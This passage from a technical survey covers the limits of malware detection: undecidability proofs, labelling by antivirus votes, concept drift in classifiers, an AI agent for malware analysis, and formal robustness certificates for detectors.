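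The puzzle is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula that joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" is true for at least one assignment of values. Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check, and that a quick method for finding solutions would yield one for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Quick" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Nobody has found a quick method for satisfiability, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

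Spinellis's virus is a triple $(f, s, c)$. The function $f$ makes the next copy and contains the formula, $s$ records whether any assignment has worked so far, and $c$ is a counter whose binary digits give the next assignment to try. Each copy tries one assignment, updates $s$ and adds 1 to $c$, until $c$ reaches $2^N$ for a formula with $N$ variables. His example is the formula $(x_0 \vee x_1) \wedge \neg x_0$, which reads "$x_0$ or $x_1$, and not $x_0$":

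| Counter $c$ | $x_0$ | $x_1$ | Formula | $s$ in the next copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false | false |
| 1 | true | false | false | false |
| 2 | false | true | true | true |
| 3 | true | true | false | true |

After four generations the virus has the form $(f, \text{true}, 4)$, which it can reach only if the formula has a solution. A detector that could quickly and reliably tell whether $(f, \text{true}, 2^N)$ descends from $(f, \text{false}, 0)$ would therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

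This shows that recognizing such viruses is at least as hard as satisfiability. For the problem to be NP-complete, a "yes" answer must also be quick to check. This is true for these particular viruses, since a satisfying assignment is enough evidence, but Spinellis doesn't show it for bounded-length viruses in general. The difficulty also applies to the whole family of viruses, one for each formula. An antivirus firm could work out the answer for a single known virus once, however slowly, and build it into the product.

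Spinellis also describes a workaround in which a detector flags every triple that contains this $f$, whatever the values of $s$ and $c$. The detector would run in time proportional to the length of the file and catch every form of the virus. It would raise false alarms on triples that the virus never produces, but Spinellis expects users to tolerate them.

### Self-rewriting viruses and grammars

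Augusto (2026), in *Metamorphism*, a working paper on self-rewriting viruses, sets out three decision problems:

- Can a program decide in finite time whether a given piece of code is a virus? No.
- Can a program decide in finite time whether one piece of code is an evolved form of another? No.
- Can any string that a computer is able to compute turn up in the evolution of some virus? Yes.

Augusto credits all three answers to Cohen and gives no new proofs. The "yes" answer means that a virus can carry out any computation through its successive copies, much as Spinellis's virus searches for a solution to a formula.

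The paper's own argument concerns viruses generated by a van Wijngaarden grammar. A grammar is a set of rules for producing strings. This kind has two levels, and the upper-level rules determine the rules, possibly infinitely many, that produce the strings. A virus built this way could change both its text and its method of rewriting itself. By an earlier theorem, these grammars can generate any set of strings that a program can list, including sets for which no program can decide membership. Augusto concludes that the membership problem for such viruses is unsolvable.

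That is true of the class as a whole but not of every virus in it, since many of these grammars are simple. Augusto's example of an unsolvable case is a grammar that generates only the string "a". It has infinitely many derivations of that string, but a program can decide membership by checking whether the input is "a". The paper also describes these viruses as virtually undetectable by current antivirus products, but it reports no test of any product.

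### Detectors that remain possible

Cohen's theorem and Rice's theorem rule out a detector that always finishes and is right about every program. Detection becomes possible if the detector doesn't have to always finish or doesn't have to be right about every program.

A detector can, for instance, make only one kind of error, either false alarms or misses. Evans mentions the extreme cases, which flag everything or nothing. A less extreme detector could run each program for a million steps in a closed environment and flag it only if it infected something. It would raise no false alarms, but it would miss any virus that took longer to infect anything. Cohen points out that infection requires the ability to write, so a detector that cleared only programs with no means of changing a file would never miss a virus, but it would flag every text editor.

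Limits on memory also help, at least in theory. The proofs assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. If a program runs without outside input and the whole machine returns to exactly the same state, the program will repeat forever. One could therefore decide whether it halts by running it for as many steps as the machine has states. That would take too long even on the very small machine Evans uses as an example, whose 16 kilobytes (131,072 bits) of memory can be in $2^{131{,}072}$ different states, a number with 39,457 digits.

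Bergstra and Ponse (2004), in *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, change the query that the program in Cohen's argument sends to the detector. Their program queries a forecasting tool about whether there is a hazard, then runs $P$ if the answer is "yes" and $Q$ if it is "no". A "yes" should mean that $P$ is hazardous, and a "no" that $Q$ is safe. If $P$ just stops and $Q$ does something dangerous, both answers are wrong.

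Bergstra and Ponse's alternative, risk assessment, tests only whether $P$ is secure. If it is, the program does $P$, and if not, it does $Q$. When $P$ just stops, the right answer is "yes", the program stops, and there is no contradiction. Bergstra and Ponse prove that a tool can always answer this question for regular behaviors, those that a finite set of equations can describe, and that the work grows only in proportion to the number of equations. The question stays decidable if the program also has a stack, a memory in which it can reach only the most recently stored item. It becomes undecidable if the program has an unlimited tape to read and write, or if running forever counts as a hazard.

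However, the tool treats a program as secure if it finds no hazards before the program ends or first calls something outside the system. If contacting a server counts as such a call, a program that began by downloading its instructions would pass, whatever it did with them afterwards.

In *Formalization of malware through process calculi*, Jacob, Filiol and Debar (2009) model malware as processes that exchange messages with their surroundings. This approach suits programs that hide inside an operating system or split their work among several files. Detection is still undecidable in their full model, but they identify restricted parts of it in which detection is decidable.

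### Checking one classifier on files of limited length

Someone who wants to verify a finished classifier faces a different question from Cohen's. Deciding whether a program is malicious, for all programs, is impossible under any behavioral definition that some programs meet and others don't. But the engineer has a fixed classifier $f$ and wants to know whether it agrees with a reference function $g$, which gives the correct label for each file:

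$$\text{for every file } x \text{ of at most } n \text{ bytes: } f(x) = g(x).$$

This is decidable in principle if $g$ is a program that always gives an answer. There are only finitely many files of at most $n$ bytes, so a computer could run $f$ and $g$ on each and stop at the first disagreement. A model like Anderson and Roth's always gives an answer, since it finishes after extracting the features and going through its 100 trees.

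A finite set of files has a finite table of correct labels, and a program can look up answers in that table. Cohen's contradiction does not apply here because a contradictory program would have to contain a copy of the table, which would make it far longer than $n$ bytes and so too long to be in the set. (A short program could instead call a classifier already installed on the computer. The short program's correct label would then depend on which classifier that was, and the check would find the error.) Cohen's theorem does rule out a single program that produces the correct table for every $n$.

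Checking every possible file is infeasible. There are about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ files of exactly ten bytes, which is far too short for a Windows program, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 38 million years.

A proof doesn't have to try every file, as the toy detector in the first section showed, but proving that $f$ gives the correct label also requires $g$. An engineer could use the antivirus vote behind EMBER2024's labels in place of $g$, but nobody has the full table for maliciousness itself, only entries for the few files that analysts have labeled.

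## Why can the malicious files not be listed, and what do labelled samples tell us?

More collecting would not complete the table of correct labels, because a single malicious file has more variants than any computer could store. An attacker who appends 16 bytes of padding, which Windows ignores, gets a different file that normally behaves in the same way. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the number of variants is

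$$256^{16} = 2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}.$$

With 17 bytes there are 256 times as many, and without a limit on file length the list never ends.

A scanner can handle padded copies by skipping the padding and storing one entry for the whole group, but attackers can also change the parts of the file that Windows does read. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, did this to test antivirus engines, the scanning programs inside antivirus products. They put four known ransomware programs through two obfuscation tools, which rewrite code to make it harder to analyze, and got 120 files that were new to VirusTotal. They ran each file in a virtual machine to confirm that it still worked as ransomware.

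Nobody can count the malicious files that could exist, but several organizations count those they find. AV-TEST's *Malware*, the statistics page of a German institute that tests antivirus products, reports over 450,000 new programs a day. This includes potentially unwanted programs, so the figure for malware alone is lower. The figure is also rounded and seldom revised, since the same sentence was on the site in July 2022. AV-TEST's *Heightened threat scenario* (2019) gives a more exact figure for 2018 of 376,639 new samples a day.

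Kaspersky's *The number of the year* reports an average of 500,000 malicious files a day from November 2024 through October 2025, 7% more than in the previous year. The company's count of 33.4 million unique files for 2020, cited in the first section, averages only about 91,000 a day, so Kaspersky presumably counted different things for the two figures. All these counts leave out malware that nobody has recognized yet. They also don't reliably indicate the number of attacks, because according to AV-TEST many samples are active only briefly.

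Language models give attackers another way to produce variants. In November 2025 Google's threat-intelligence group described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental malicious script designed to ask Google's Gemini model for rewritten versions of its own code. Google judged that the script was still in development and could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. In June 2026 AV-TEST wrote that AI-driven systems had helped attackers develop malware faster. The institute's published daily count hasn't changed, so it can't be used to measure how much faster.

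### Collections of labeled files

Researchers work with labeled collections instead of a complete list, and the early ones were small. Drebin has 5,560 malicious Android apps from 2010 to 2012, in 179 families, which are groups of samples that behave alike (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025, *LAMDA*). Before the first EMBER dataset appeared in 2018, researchers who trained malware classifiers used private data or only a few thousand files, according to Joyce and colleagues. SOREL-20M, published in 2020, has 20 million files and was the first large labeled dataset to include the malicious programs themselves, in disarmed form. VirusShare had more than 41 million files when Joyce and colleagues wrote, but none are harmless, so researchers can't use it alone to measure false alarms.

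EMBER2024 has 3,238,315 files that people first submitted to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. For each of 64 weeks, Joyce and colleagues drew 50,500 files at random, half malicious and half harmless. Each week's sample has 45,000 Windows programs (30,000 32-bit, 10,000 64-bit and 5,000 built on Microsoft's .NET platform), 4,000 Android apps, 1,000 PDF documents and 500 Linux programs. The first 52 weeks are for training and the last 12 for testing.

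The files are drawn at random, but from a pool that covers only part of the world's malware. The pool contains only files that somebody sent to VirusTotal, and Joyce and colleagues also excluded files over 100 megabytes and near-copies of files they had already chosen that week. Even after these exclusions, 12 of the 6,787 families they identified supply 34% of the malicious files in the training and test sets, while 3,124 families have five files or fewer.

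The 6,315 malicious files that every engine initially missed form a separate "challenge" set. Joyce and colleagues mixed them with the 303,000 harmless test files and ran a tree-based classifier on the mixture. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of alarms that are correct as the threshold is lowered to catch more of the malware. A perfect classifier scores 1. The tree-based classifier scored 0.997 on the ordinary test set and 0.572 on the challenge mixture.

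The rarity of malware in the challenge mixture explains only a little of that drop. This measure tends to fall when malware is rarer, and the mixture had 48 harmless files for every malicious one. But Joyce and colleagues also tested the same type of classifier on 2,709 malicious files from 75 families that were absent from the training set. The score was still 0.899, although harmless files outnumbered the malicious ones by 112 to one. The files that fooled the antivirus engines mostly seem to be hard for the classifier too.

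### Labels by vote

EMBER2024's labels come from the engines on VirusTotal. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file malicious if five unrelated products flagged it, and harmless only if no engine flagged it when rescanned at least 30 days after its first submission. They discarded everything in between. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), a study of Android classifiers, similarly left out apps flagged by one to three engines. These made up about 13% of AndroZoo, its source archive of more than 8.5 million apps. Accuracy figures from such data don't measure how well a classifier handles the disputed files, which are presumably among the hardest to classify.

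Researchers disagree about how many votes a malicious label should require. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal and could determine the labeling method in 93. In 50 of those, one vote was enough to label a file malicious. To find out how much the required number of votes matters, Zhu's team took 14,423 Windows files that VirusTotal first received on August 31, 2018, about half of which had at least one vote that day. They had VirusTotal rescan the files daily for 396 days and tracked the verdicts of 65 engines.

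The engines changed their verdicts 2,571,809 times. Over two-thirds of these changes were part of brief reversals, in which an engine switched its verdict and switched back the next day. About 67% of the changes followed an update to the engine. In 15% of all changes, though, an engine with the same version number and update date gave different verdicts on two consecutive scans, and Zhu and colleagues had no good explanation for this. Only 1,352 files had no verdict changes, and every engine called all of them harmless throughout.

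A threshold of one vote was the most popular rule in the literature but one of the least stable. It labelled 41.6% of the files malicious on some days and harmless on others. Requiring two votes cut that share to 3.1%. The share stayed below 10% for thresholds from two to 31 and reached 45% at a threshold of 50.

Zhu and colleagues caution that a stable label can still be wrong. One reason is that the engines' votes aren't independent. Within a group of six engines, any two gave nearly identical sequences of verdicts on about 98% of the files, so six votes from that group may carry little more information than one. EMBER2024's condition that the products be unrelated helps only when somebody knows which products are related. Microsoft's and McAfee's engines gave verdicts that matched almost as closely, although different companies run them.

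To check whether the votes were correct, Zhu and colleagues needed files whose true labels didn't depend on any engine. They used the 120 ransomware files, 156 ordinary harmless programs they built from source code, and 80 obfuscated copies of two other harmless programs, a text editor and a sorting program they wrote themselves. The engines raised almost no false alarms on the ordinary programs. About three-quarters of the engines flagged at least one of the obfuscated copies, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them.

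If a quarter of the 65 engines, about 16, each flagged at least 70% of the copies, then the copies received at least 11 malware votes on average. A five-vote rule would probably have labeled many of them as malware, though discounting related engines would lower the vote count. A sorting routine proved correct could therefore be labeled malicious in a training set. A classifier trained on such labels may learn to treat obfuscation as malicious, and a test that uses the same labels would score this mistake as correct.

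Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on the obfuscated files, only thresholds between about 45 and 55 votes made at least 95% of the malicious labels correct while still catching half of the ransomware. These experiments used few files and no malware other than ransomware, so the exact percentages may not hold for other kinds.

### An AI agent that argues for a verdict

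A more laborious way to label a file is to have an expert take the program apart. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (2025) introduced a prototype AI agent that does this without human help. A language model calls analysis tools, including decompilers, which turn machine code into something closer to source code. The agent works through the program's functions one at a time and records what it finds in a "chain of evidence" that a human can check. Before giving a verdict, it can run a validator that compares the claims in its report with the evidence.

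One of Microsoft's examples was a tool for shutting down antivirus programs. Project Ire correctly classified it as malicious but misidentified one function as a defense against debugging. The validator marked that claim as unsupported.

Microsoft tested the Project Ire agent on two sets of files and reported precision, the share of alarms that were correct, and recall, the share of malware caught. The first set consisted of public Windows drivers, the programs that let Windows work with hardware. The malicious drivers came from a database of drivers that attackers have used to get around security controls, and the harmless ones came from Windows Update. Precision was 0.98 and recall was 0.83. The agent flagged 2% of the harmless drivers.

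The second set was much harder. It had nearly 4,000 files that none of Microsoft's other automated tools could classify and that were waiting for expert review. Precision was 0.89, recall was 0.26, and the false-alarm rate was 4%. These rates imply that slightly more than half of the files were malicious and that the agent missed roughly 1,600 of them. An alarm from Project Ire was therefore good evidence that a file was malicious, but a "harmless" verdict was weak evidence that it was safe.

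Language models have improved since that test, and a current agent may well catch more. But Microsoft also points out that malware classification "lacks a computable validator". A computer can check whether a list is sorted, but only expert review can confirm that a program is malicious. The agent's own validator checks only whether the evidence supports the report's statements. Many facts it could confirm, such as that a program resists reverse engineering, are true of both malicious and harmless software.

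### What a perfect test score would mean

Suppose that the labels are correct and that a classifier catches all of 10,000 malicious test files. This is generous, since the EMBER2024 classifier missed about one in 18 at a 1% false-alarm rate. Let $p$ be the true miss rate, the probability that the classifier misses a randomly chosen malicious file. If the $n$ test files are independent draws, the probability of no misses is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still gives a perfect score at least a 5% chance satisfies

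$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, rounded, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 10,000 files, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%.

Even a miss rate of 0.03% would let through 135 files a day, or about 49,000 a year, at AV-TEST's figure of 450,000 new files a day. The true number could be zero, but the test cannot rule out 135. The classifier would need a perfect score on 1.35 million files to lower the bound to one missed file a day.

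Even this bound depends on the samples being independent, which is doubtful because malware comes in families. Suppose the 10,000 files are 100 close variants from each of 100 families, and the classifier gives every file in a family the same verdict. The test then contains only 100 independent results, and the bound rises to about 3%, or 13,500 missed files a day.

### Tests in order of time

The bound also assumes that future malware will resemble the sample. Researchers use the term concept drift for changes over time in the data a classifier receives. Some drift in malware is deliberate. *Trident* (2026) cites a finding that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools. A developer can keep changing a program until the tools stop flagging it and only then release it.

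A small amount of drift can push the miss rate above the bound. If 1% of tomorrow's malware is a new kind that the classifier misses half the time, the overall miss rate is at least 0.5%. That is at least 2,250 missed files a day instead of 135, and a test on older files would not reveal the increase.

Pendlebury and colleagues measured how much error cross-validation, the usual way of testing, fails to reveal. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and tried two published classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. In cross-validation, researchers shuffle the files, divide them into ten parts, and test a model on each part after training it on the other nine. The model can thus learn from a December 2016 app before it classifies one from January 2014, and it has usually been trained on some member of every malware family. For a realistic comparison, Pendlebury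 and colleagues trained the classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years.

The table gives the F1 scores. The last column, which is plain arithmetic, shows what a program that flags every file would score.

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| In order of time, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
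| In order of time, 90% malware in training and testing | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

When the files were put in order of time, DREBIN's score fell by about a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half. Both scores rise again in the last row only because almost all the files in that test are malware. A program that flags every file would score slightly higher than DREBIN on that test.

*DRMD* (2025) lists three conditions for a fair test of this kind:

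- every training file is older than every test file;
- all the test files come from the same period;
- the share of malware in the test matches the share in the real world.

Without the second condition, a classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones instead of malware from harmless software. This can happen if the harmless test apps are newer than the malicious ones and use Android functions that didn't exist when the malware was written. EMBER2024 meets the first two conditions but not the third, since half of its files are malicious. This proportion affects F1 and similar scores but not the miss rate, which depends only on the malicious files.

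Pendlebury and colleagues also proposed a single number for a classifier's performance over time, the area under time (AUT). If $P_k$ is its score in period $k$ and there are $N$ periods, then

$$\mathrm{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{P_k + P_{k+1}}{2}.$$

A classifier that scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three successive months has an AUT of 0.6, the same as one that scores 0.6 every month. AUT is useful for ranking classifiers over the same period, but anyone who wants to predict how a classifier will perform next month needs the separate monthly scores.

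LAMDA, the dataset that Haque and colleagues built, covers a much longer period, with 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained four types of classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding out the last month of each year for testing. A tree-based model missed 1.7% of the malware in those two months. It missed an average of 50.5% in 2016–17 (standard deviation 31 percentage points) and 64.1% in 2018–25 (standard deviation 23 points). The other three types did about as badly. The tree-based model's false-alarm rate meanwhile fell from 2.7% to 1.3%, so over time it labelled a larger share of both malware and harmless apps as harmless.

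If that model had missed the same 1.7% of 10,000 malicious apps from the two held-back months, the usual 95% confidence interval would have run from about 1.5% to 2.0%. That would be a sound estimate for those months, but the average miss rate in 2016–17 was 29 times as high. A larger sample from the same months would have narrowed the interval without bringing it closer to the later rate.

The size of the drop depends on the dataset. When Haque and colleagues repeated the experiment on an older Android dataset, API Graph, the same type of model missed 22% of the malware in the year after its training data, 48% the following year, and about 45% on average in the four years after that. A 64% miss rate is also unrealistic for an antivirus product, because no vendor would leave a classifier unchanged for a decade. The decline can be slight over shorter periods. EMBER2024's test files are one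 to 12 weeks newer than its training data, and Joyce and colleagues concluded from the high scores that their classifiers could withstand several weeks of drift. However, the classifier did worse on files from new families.

The obvious remedy is to retrain the classifier. In active learning, experts periodically label a selection of new files, and the vendor retrains the classifier with those files included. *Trident* describes this as effective but expensive because of the experts' time. Even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time, according to experiments in *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of Pendlebury and colleagues' study.

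*ADAPT* (2025) reduces manual labelling by using the classifier's own confident predictions as labels for new files. Drift lowers the classifier's confidence more for malware than for harmless software, so the method sets a separate confidence threshold for each. But if the classifier is confidently wrong about a new malware family, retraining can reinforce the error.

A vendor could try to retrain only when the miss rate starts to rise, but that requires measuring the miss rate. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out that monitoring the error rate requires correct labels immediately, whereas malware labels usually arrive late. For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues waited at least 90 days before collecting the engines' final verdicts. A vendor that waited as long couldn't estimate today's miss rate for three months,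 and in that time another 40 million files would appear at AV-TEST's rate.

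## What can be proved about the feature vectors close to a known sample?

A proof of local robustness starts from one labeled file and covers every feature vector close to that file's, so it needs no new labels. For the small neural networks that researchers have tried on feature vectors, software often finds such a proof in under a second. The proof's meaning for files is less clear, because many of the nearby vectors match no file, and a program's vector can change a lot while its behavior stays the same.

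### A box around one sample

Let $v_0 = \phi(x_0)$ be the feature vector of a known file $x_0$. The usual neighbourhood is the maximum-change ball, which mathematicians call an $L_\infty$ ball. It contains every vector $v$ in which no single feature differs from its value in $v_0$ by more than a chosen amount $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_i |v_i - v_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon.$$

All the features may change at once. With two features the ball is a square, and with 2,381 it is a box with 2,381 dimensions. Engineers often give each feature its own limit, which makes the box longer in some directions than in others.

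If $x_0$ is malicious, the classifier is locally robust at $v_0$ when

$$s(v) \ge \tau \quad \text{for every } v \text{ in the box}.$$

If $x_0$ is harmless, the score must stay below $\tau$ instead. A proof of either statement for one sample is a certificate, and the largest $\varepsilon$ that the proof covers is the certified radius.

The toy detector from the first section has a score of $3a - 0.5b$ and flags a file if the score is at least 1. Its known malicious sample has $a = 1$ and $b = 2$. If $a$ stays fixed and $b$ varies between 1 and 3, the score falls from 2.5 at $b = 1$ to 1.5 at $b = 3$. The lowest score is above 1, which proves that the detector flags every vector in this range. The proof still works up to $b = 4$, where the score is exactly 1, so the certified radius for $b$ is 2, or 200 text strings.

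Now let $a$ move by up to 0.4 as well. The lowest score is at $a = 0.6$ and $b = 3$:

$$3 \times 0.6 - 0.5 \times 3 = 0.3.$$

That is below 1, so the detector is not locally robust on this larger box, and the vector $(0.6, 3)$ is a counterexample. But the detector will never receive this vector, because $a$ records whether a file imports a certain function and can only be 0 or 1.

### How a verifier bounds a network's output

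A neural network computes its score in layers, where each hidden unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by learned weights, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A verifier cannot try every vector in the box, so it uses the range of each input to a layer to bound the values of the layer's units. For the lower bound on a sum, it takes the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. It then replaces negative bounds with zero and moves on to the next layer. If the lower bound on the final score is at least $\tau$, the verifier has proved that the network classifies every vector in the malicious sample's box as malicious.

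These ranges can be wider than the truth. Take a small network that computes two hidden values from $b$,

$$h_1 = \max(0, b - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, b - 2),$$

and has a score of $1.5 + h_1 - h_2$, with a threshold of 1. When $b$ is between 1 and 3, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1. Combining the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$ gives a lower bound of $1.5 + 0 - 1 = 0.5$, which is too low to prove anything. But this combination can't happen, because $h_1 = 0$ requires $b = 1$ and $h_2 = 1$ requires $b = 3$.

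One remedy is to split the box. For $b$ between 1 and 2, $h_2$ is always 0 and the score is at least 1.5. For $b$ between 2 and 3, $h_1$ is at least 1 and $h_2$ is at most 1, so the score is again at least 1.5. Together, these bounds prove the property that the single calculation could not. Splitting can take a lot of computation, though, because each hidden unit whose sum can be either positive or negative may double the number of pieces, and sixteen such units can produce 65,536.

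NNV, a verification tool from Vanderbilt University, loses less information to begin with. It describes sets of vectors with linear constraints that relate the units to one another, so in the example it would keep the fact that $h_1$ and $h_2$ depend on the same $b$. nnenum, from Stony Brook University, starts with rough descriptions of this kind and refines them where necessary. Other verifiers translate the network into a system of equations and search for an input in the box that changes the verdict.

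Verifiers of this kind generally return one of three answers. "Robust" means the bounds prove the property, and "violated" means the tool found a vector in the box that gets a different verdict. "Unknown" means the bounds were too loose or time ran out. Anyone can check a "violated" answer by running the vector through the network, but a "robust" answer is only as reliable as the verifier. Zhou (2025), in *SoundnessBench*, exposed bugs in leading verifiers by testing them on networks trained to have hard-to-find counterexamples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a yearly contest for these tools that awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong answer.

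### The BODMAS experiments

In *Case Study*, Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024) applied NNV and nnenum to malware classifiers. Their main dataset, BODMAS, has 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless Windows programs from August 2019 to September 2020, each with 2,381 features. They trained three networks, with 0, 4 and 16 hidden units. The one with no hidden units is a linear model, which computes weighted sums of the features, as the toy detector does. All three classified about 99% of the test files correctly.

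The features have very different ranges, so Robinette and colleagues set each limit as a percentage of the feature's range. If a feature runs from 3 to 567, a change of 0.1% means 0.56 in either direction. They chose 100 test files at random and used the same ones throughout. They also varied which features could move:

- all 2,381;
- 34 that they classed as discrete with a large range, such as counts of libraries;
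- 5 that they classed as continuous, such as the entropy of the file, a measure of how random its bytes are;
- the last two groups together, 39 features in all.

For each file, NNV first classified 500 random vectors from the box and stopped if the network misclassified one. Otherwise it calculated bounds, using a rough method and then, if necessary, a tighter one. The bounds were needed because a random search can easily miss a counterexample. Suppose that each of the 2,381 features can shift the output of a linear model by at most $c$. The worst vector in the box shifts it by $2381c$. In a random vector most of the shifts cancel out, and the total has a standard deviation of $c\sqrt{2381/3}$, or about $28c$, which is 85 times smaller than the worst case.

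The table shows how many of the 100 files nnenum certified.

| Features that may move | Largest change | No hidden units | 4 hidden units | 16 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,381 | 0.01% | 94 | 99 | 100 |
| All 2,381 | 0.05% | 61 | 73 | 71 |
| All 2,381 | 0.1% | 19 | 31 | 34 |
| Continuous and discrete (39) | 0.1% | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Discrete (34) | 1% | 68 | 90 | 92 |
| Continuous (5) | 10% | 56 | 81 | 82 |

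All three networks were about 99% accurate on ordinary tests, but with a 0.1% change to every feature, the certified share ranged from 19% to 34%.

The jump from 19% to 96% for the smallest network looks like a large improvement, but the classifier is the same in both rows. What changed is the size of the box. For a linear model the calculation is exact. Let $m(v)$ be the margin by which the correct class's output exceeds the other's, $w_i$ the weight of feature $i$ in that margin, and $r_i$ the feature's range. Then

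$$\text{lowest margin} = m(v_0) - \varepsilon \sum_i r_i\,|w_i|,$$

where the sum covers only the features that may move. Each added feature can only lower the result. The box for 39 features lies inside the box for all 2,381, so a certificate for the smaller box promises less. Robinette and colleagues had a good reason to prefer it, since a 0.1% change to a yes-or-no feature means nothing, but a higher percentage on an easier question doesn't show that a classifier is safer.

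The formula also explains why both tools gave identical figures for the linear model in every test. The calculation is more complicated for networks with hidden units. When every feature could change by 0.1%, NNV certified 26 files for the network with 4 hidden units and 27 for the one with 16, while nnenum certified 31 and 34. NNV's bounds were most likely too loose for the remaining files, so it returned "unknown". Some uncertified files may therefore still be robust. Computing time was not an obstacle, since the average check took about a second at most.

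The certified share also mixes two different assurances, because only 43 of the 100 sampled files were malicious. A certificate means that small changes to a file's features won't hide it if it is malicious, or set off a false alarm if it is harmless. An attacker cares mostly about the first. Anywhere from none to all of the 19 certificates could be for malicious files, so the certified share of the malware could be anything from 0% to 44%. For the 96% result, the corresponding range is 91% to 100%. The small sample adds more uncertainty, since 96 out of 100 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 90% to 98% for the true share.

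### Malware as pictures, and larger networks

Robinette and colleagues also verified classifiers that treat a program as a grayscale picture, in which each byte's value sets the shade of one pixel. Their dataset, Malimg, has 9,339 pictures from 25 malware families, and they shrank each one to 64 by 64 pixels. The networks classified malware by family, so these results don't apply to telling malware from harmless software.

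The evaluation used 125 pictures, five from each family, and allowed every pixel to change by up to 1, 2 or 3 of the 255 steps from black to white. With a limit of one step, nnenum certified 90% to 94% of the pictures, depending on the network. With a limit of three, it certified 82% for the linear model but only 64% and 66% for the two networks with hidden layers. Results also differed widely between families. With a limit of two steps, NNV certified none of the five Autorun.K pictures and all five Skintrim.N pictures on every network, although Skintrim.N had fewer training pictures.

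Verification also took longer here, with the average check for the largest network and largest change taking nearly 12 minutes with NNV and about 43 seconds with nnenum. The neighbourhood suits pictures better than programs, since adding 1 to every byte would almost certainly stop a program from running.

Malware has since become a standard test problem for verifiers. Kaulen and colleagues list a malware-classification benchmark called MalBeWare in the 2025 contest's regular track, which consists of problems that at least half of the participating teams voted to include. Its networks have about 4,000 inputs and between 102,000 and 1.5 million parameters, while the largest of the three BODMAS networks has about 38,000 parameters. Four of the seven tools in the final ranking were entered in it, including NNV and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN. These tools work on neural networks, but the best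 detector in Ponte and colleagues' comparison was a set of decision trees, which needs different verification methods.

### Random noise and worst-case changes

Randomized smoothing is another way to get a certificate, and it works for trees as well as networks because it never looks inside the classifier. The program makes many randomly altered copies of a feature vector, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that such a vote comes with a guarantee if the alterations consist of normally distributed noise on every feature. Suppose that the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and that the winning class would get at least a share $p > 0.5$ of all possible votes. Then no change shorter than

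$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the winner, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The length of a change is its $L_2$ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the features. Although the votes come from random noise, the guarantee covers the worst change that an attacker could choose within that distance.

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) adapts this to the 2,381 EMBER features and a tree-based classifier. The method divides the features into groups of about 50. To make each altered copy, it sets 20% of the groups to zero and adds noise to 10% of the features in the remaining groups. The classifier votes on 50 copies. In the paper's worked example, the classifier labels 90 of 100 copies as malicious. This gives an estimated lower bound on $p$ of about 0.78 and, with $\sigma = 0.3$, a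 certified radius of 0.23.

Giri and colleagues claim that this radius covers every change up to that length, which would make it a worst-case guarantee. However, the theorem behind the formula requires noise on all the features, and their method adds noise to only about 8% of them in any one copy. They describe the original approach as "not directly applicable" to malware features, yet they use its formula without a new proof.

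A simple example shows that the formula can fail for this method. Suppose a classifier flags a vector as malicious when one feature is above 0.99, and the sample has a value of 1. In a random copy, that feature becomes zero with probability 0.2, receives noise with probability 0.08, and stays at 1 with probability 0.72. The classifier flags every copy in which the feature stays at 1 and about half of the noisy ones, so malicious wins with about 76% of the votes. The formula gives a radius of about 0.21. But if an attacker lowers the feature by 0.02, to 0.98, the copies in which it is left unchanged all switch to harmless, and the malicious share falls to about 4%.

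With noise on every feature, only 51.3% of the votes would have been for "malicious", and the formula would have given a radius of 0.01, exactly the distance from the sample to the point where the verdict changes.

A real classifier with many trees is probably less fragile than this example. Giri and colleagues rewrote malicious programs with PyMetaEngine, a tool that changes a program's machine code but keeps the program working. An ordinary classifier still caught 99.80% of the rewritten files, and the smoothed one caught 99.86%. Large differences appeared only after the researchers also disturbed the feature vectors at random. When they disturbed 40% of the feature groups, the ordinary classifier caught 84.14% and the smoothed one 99.60%.

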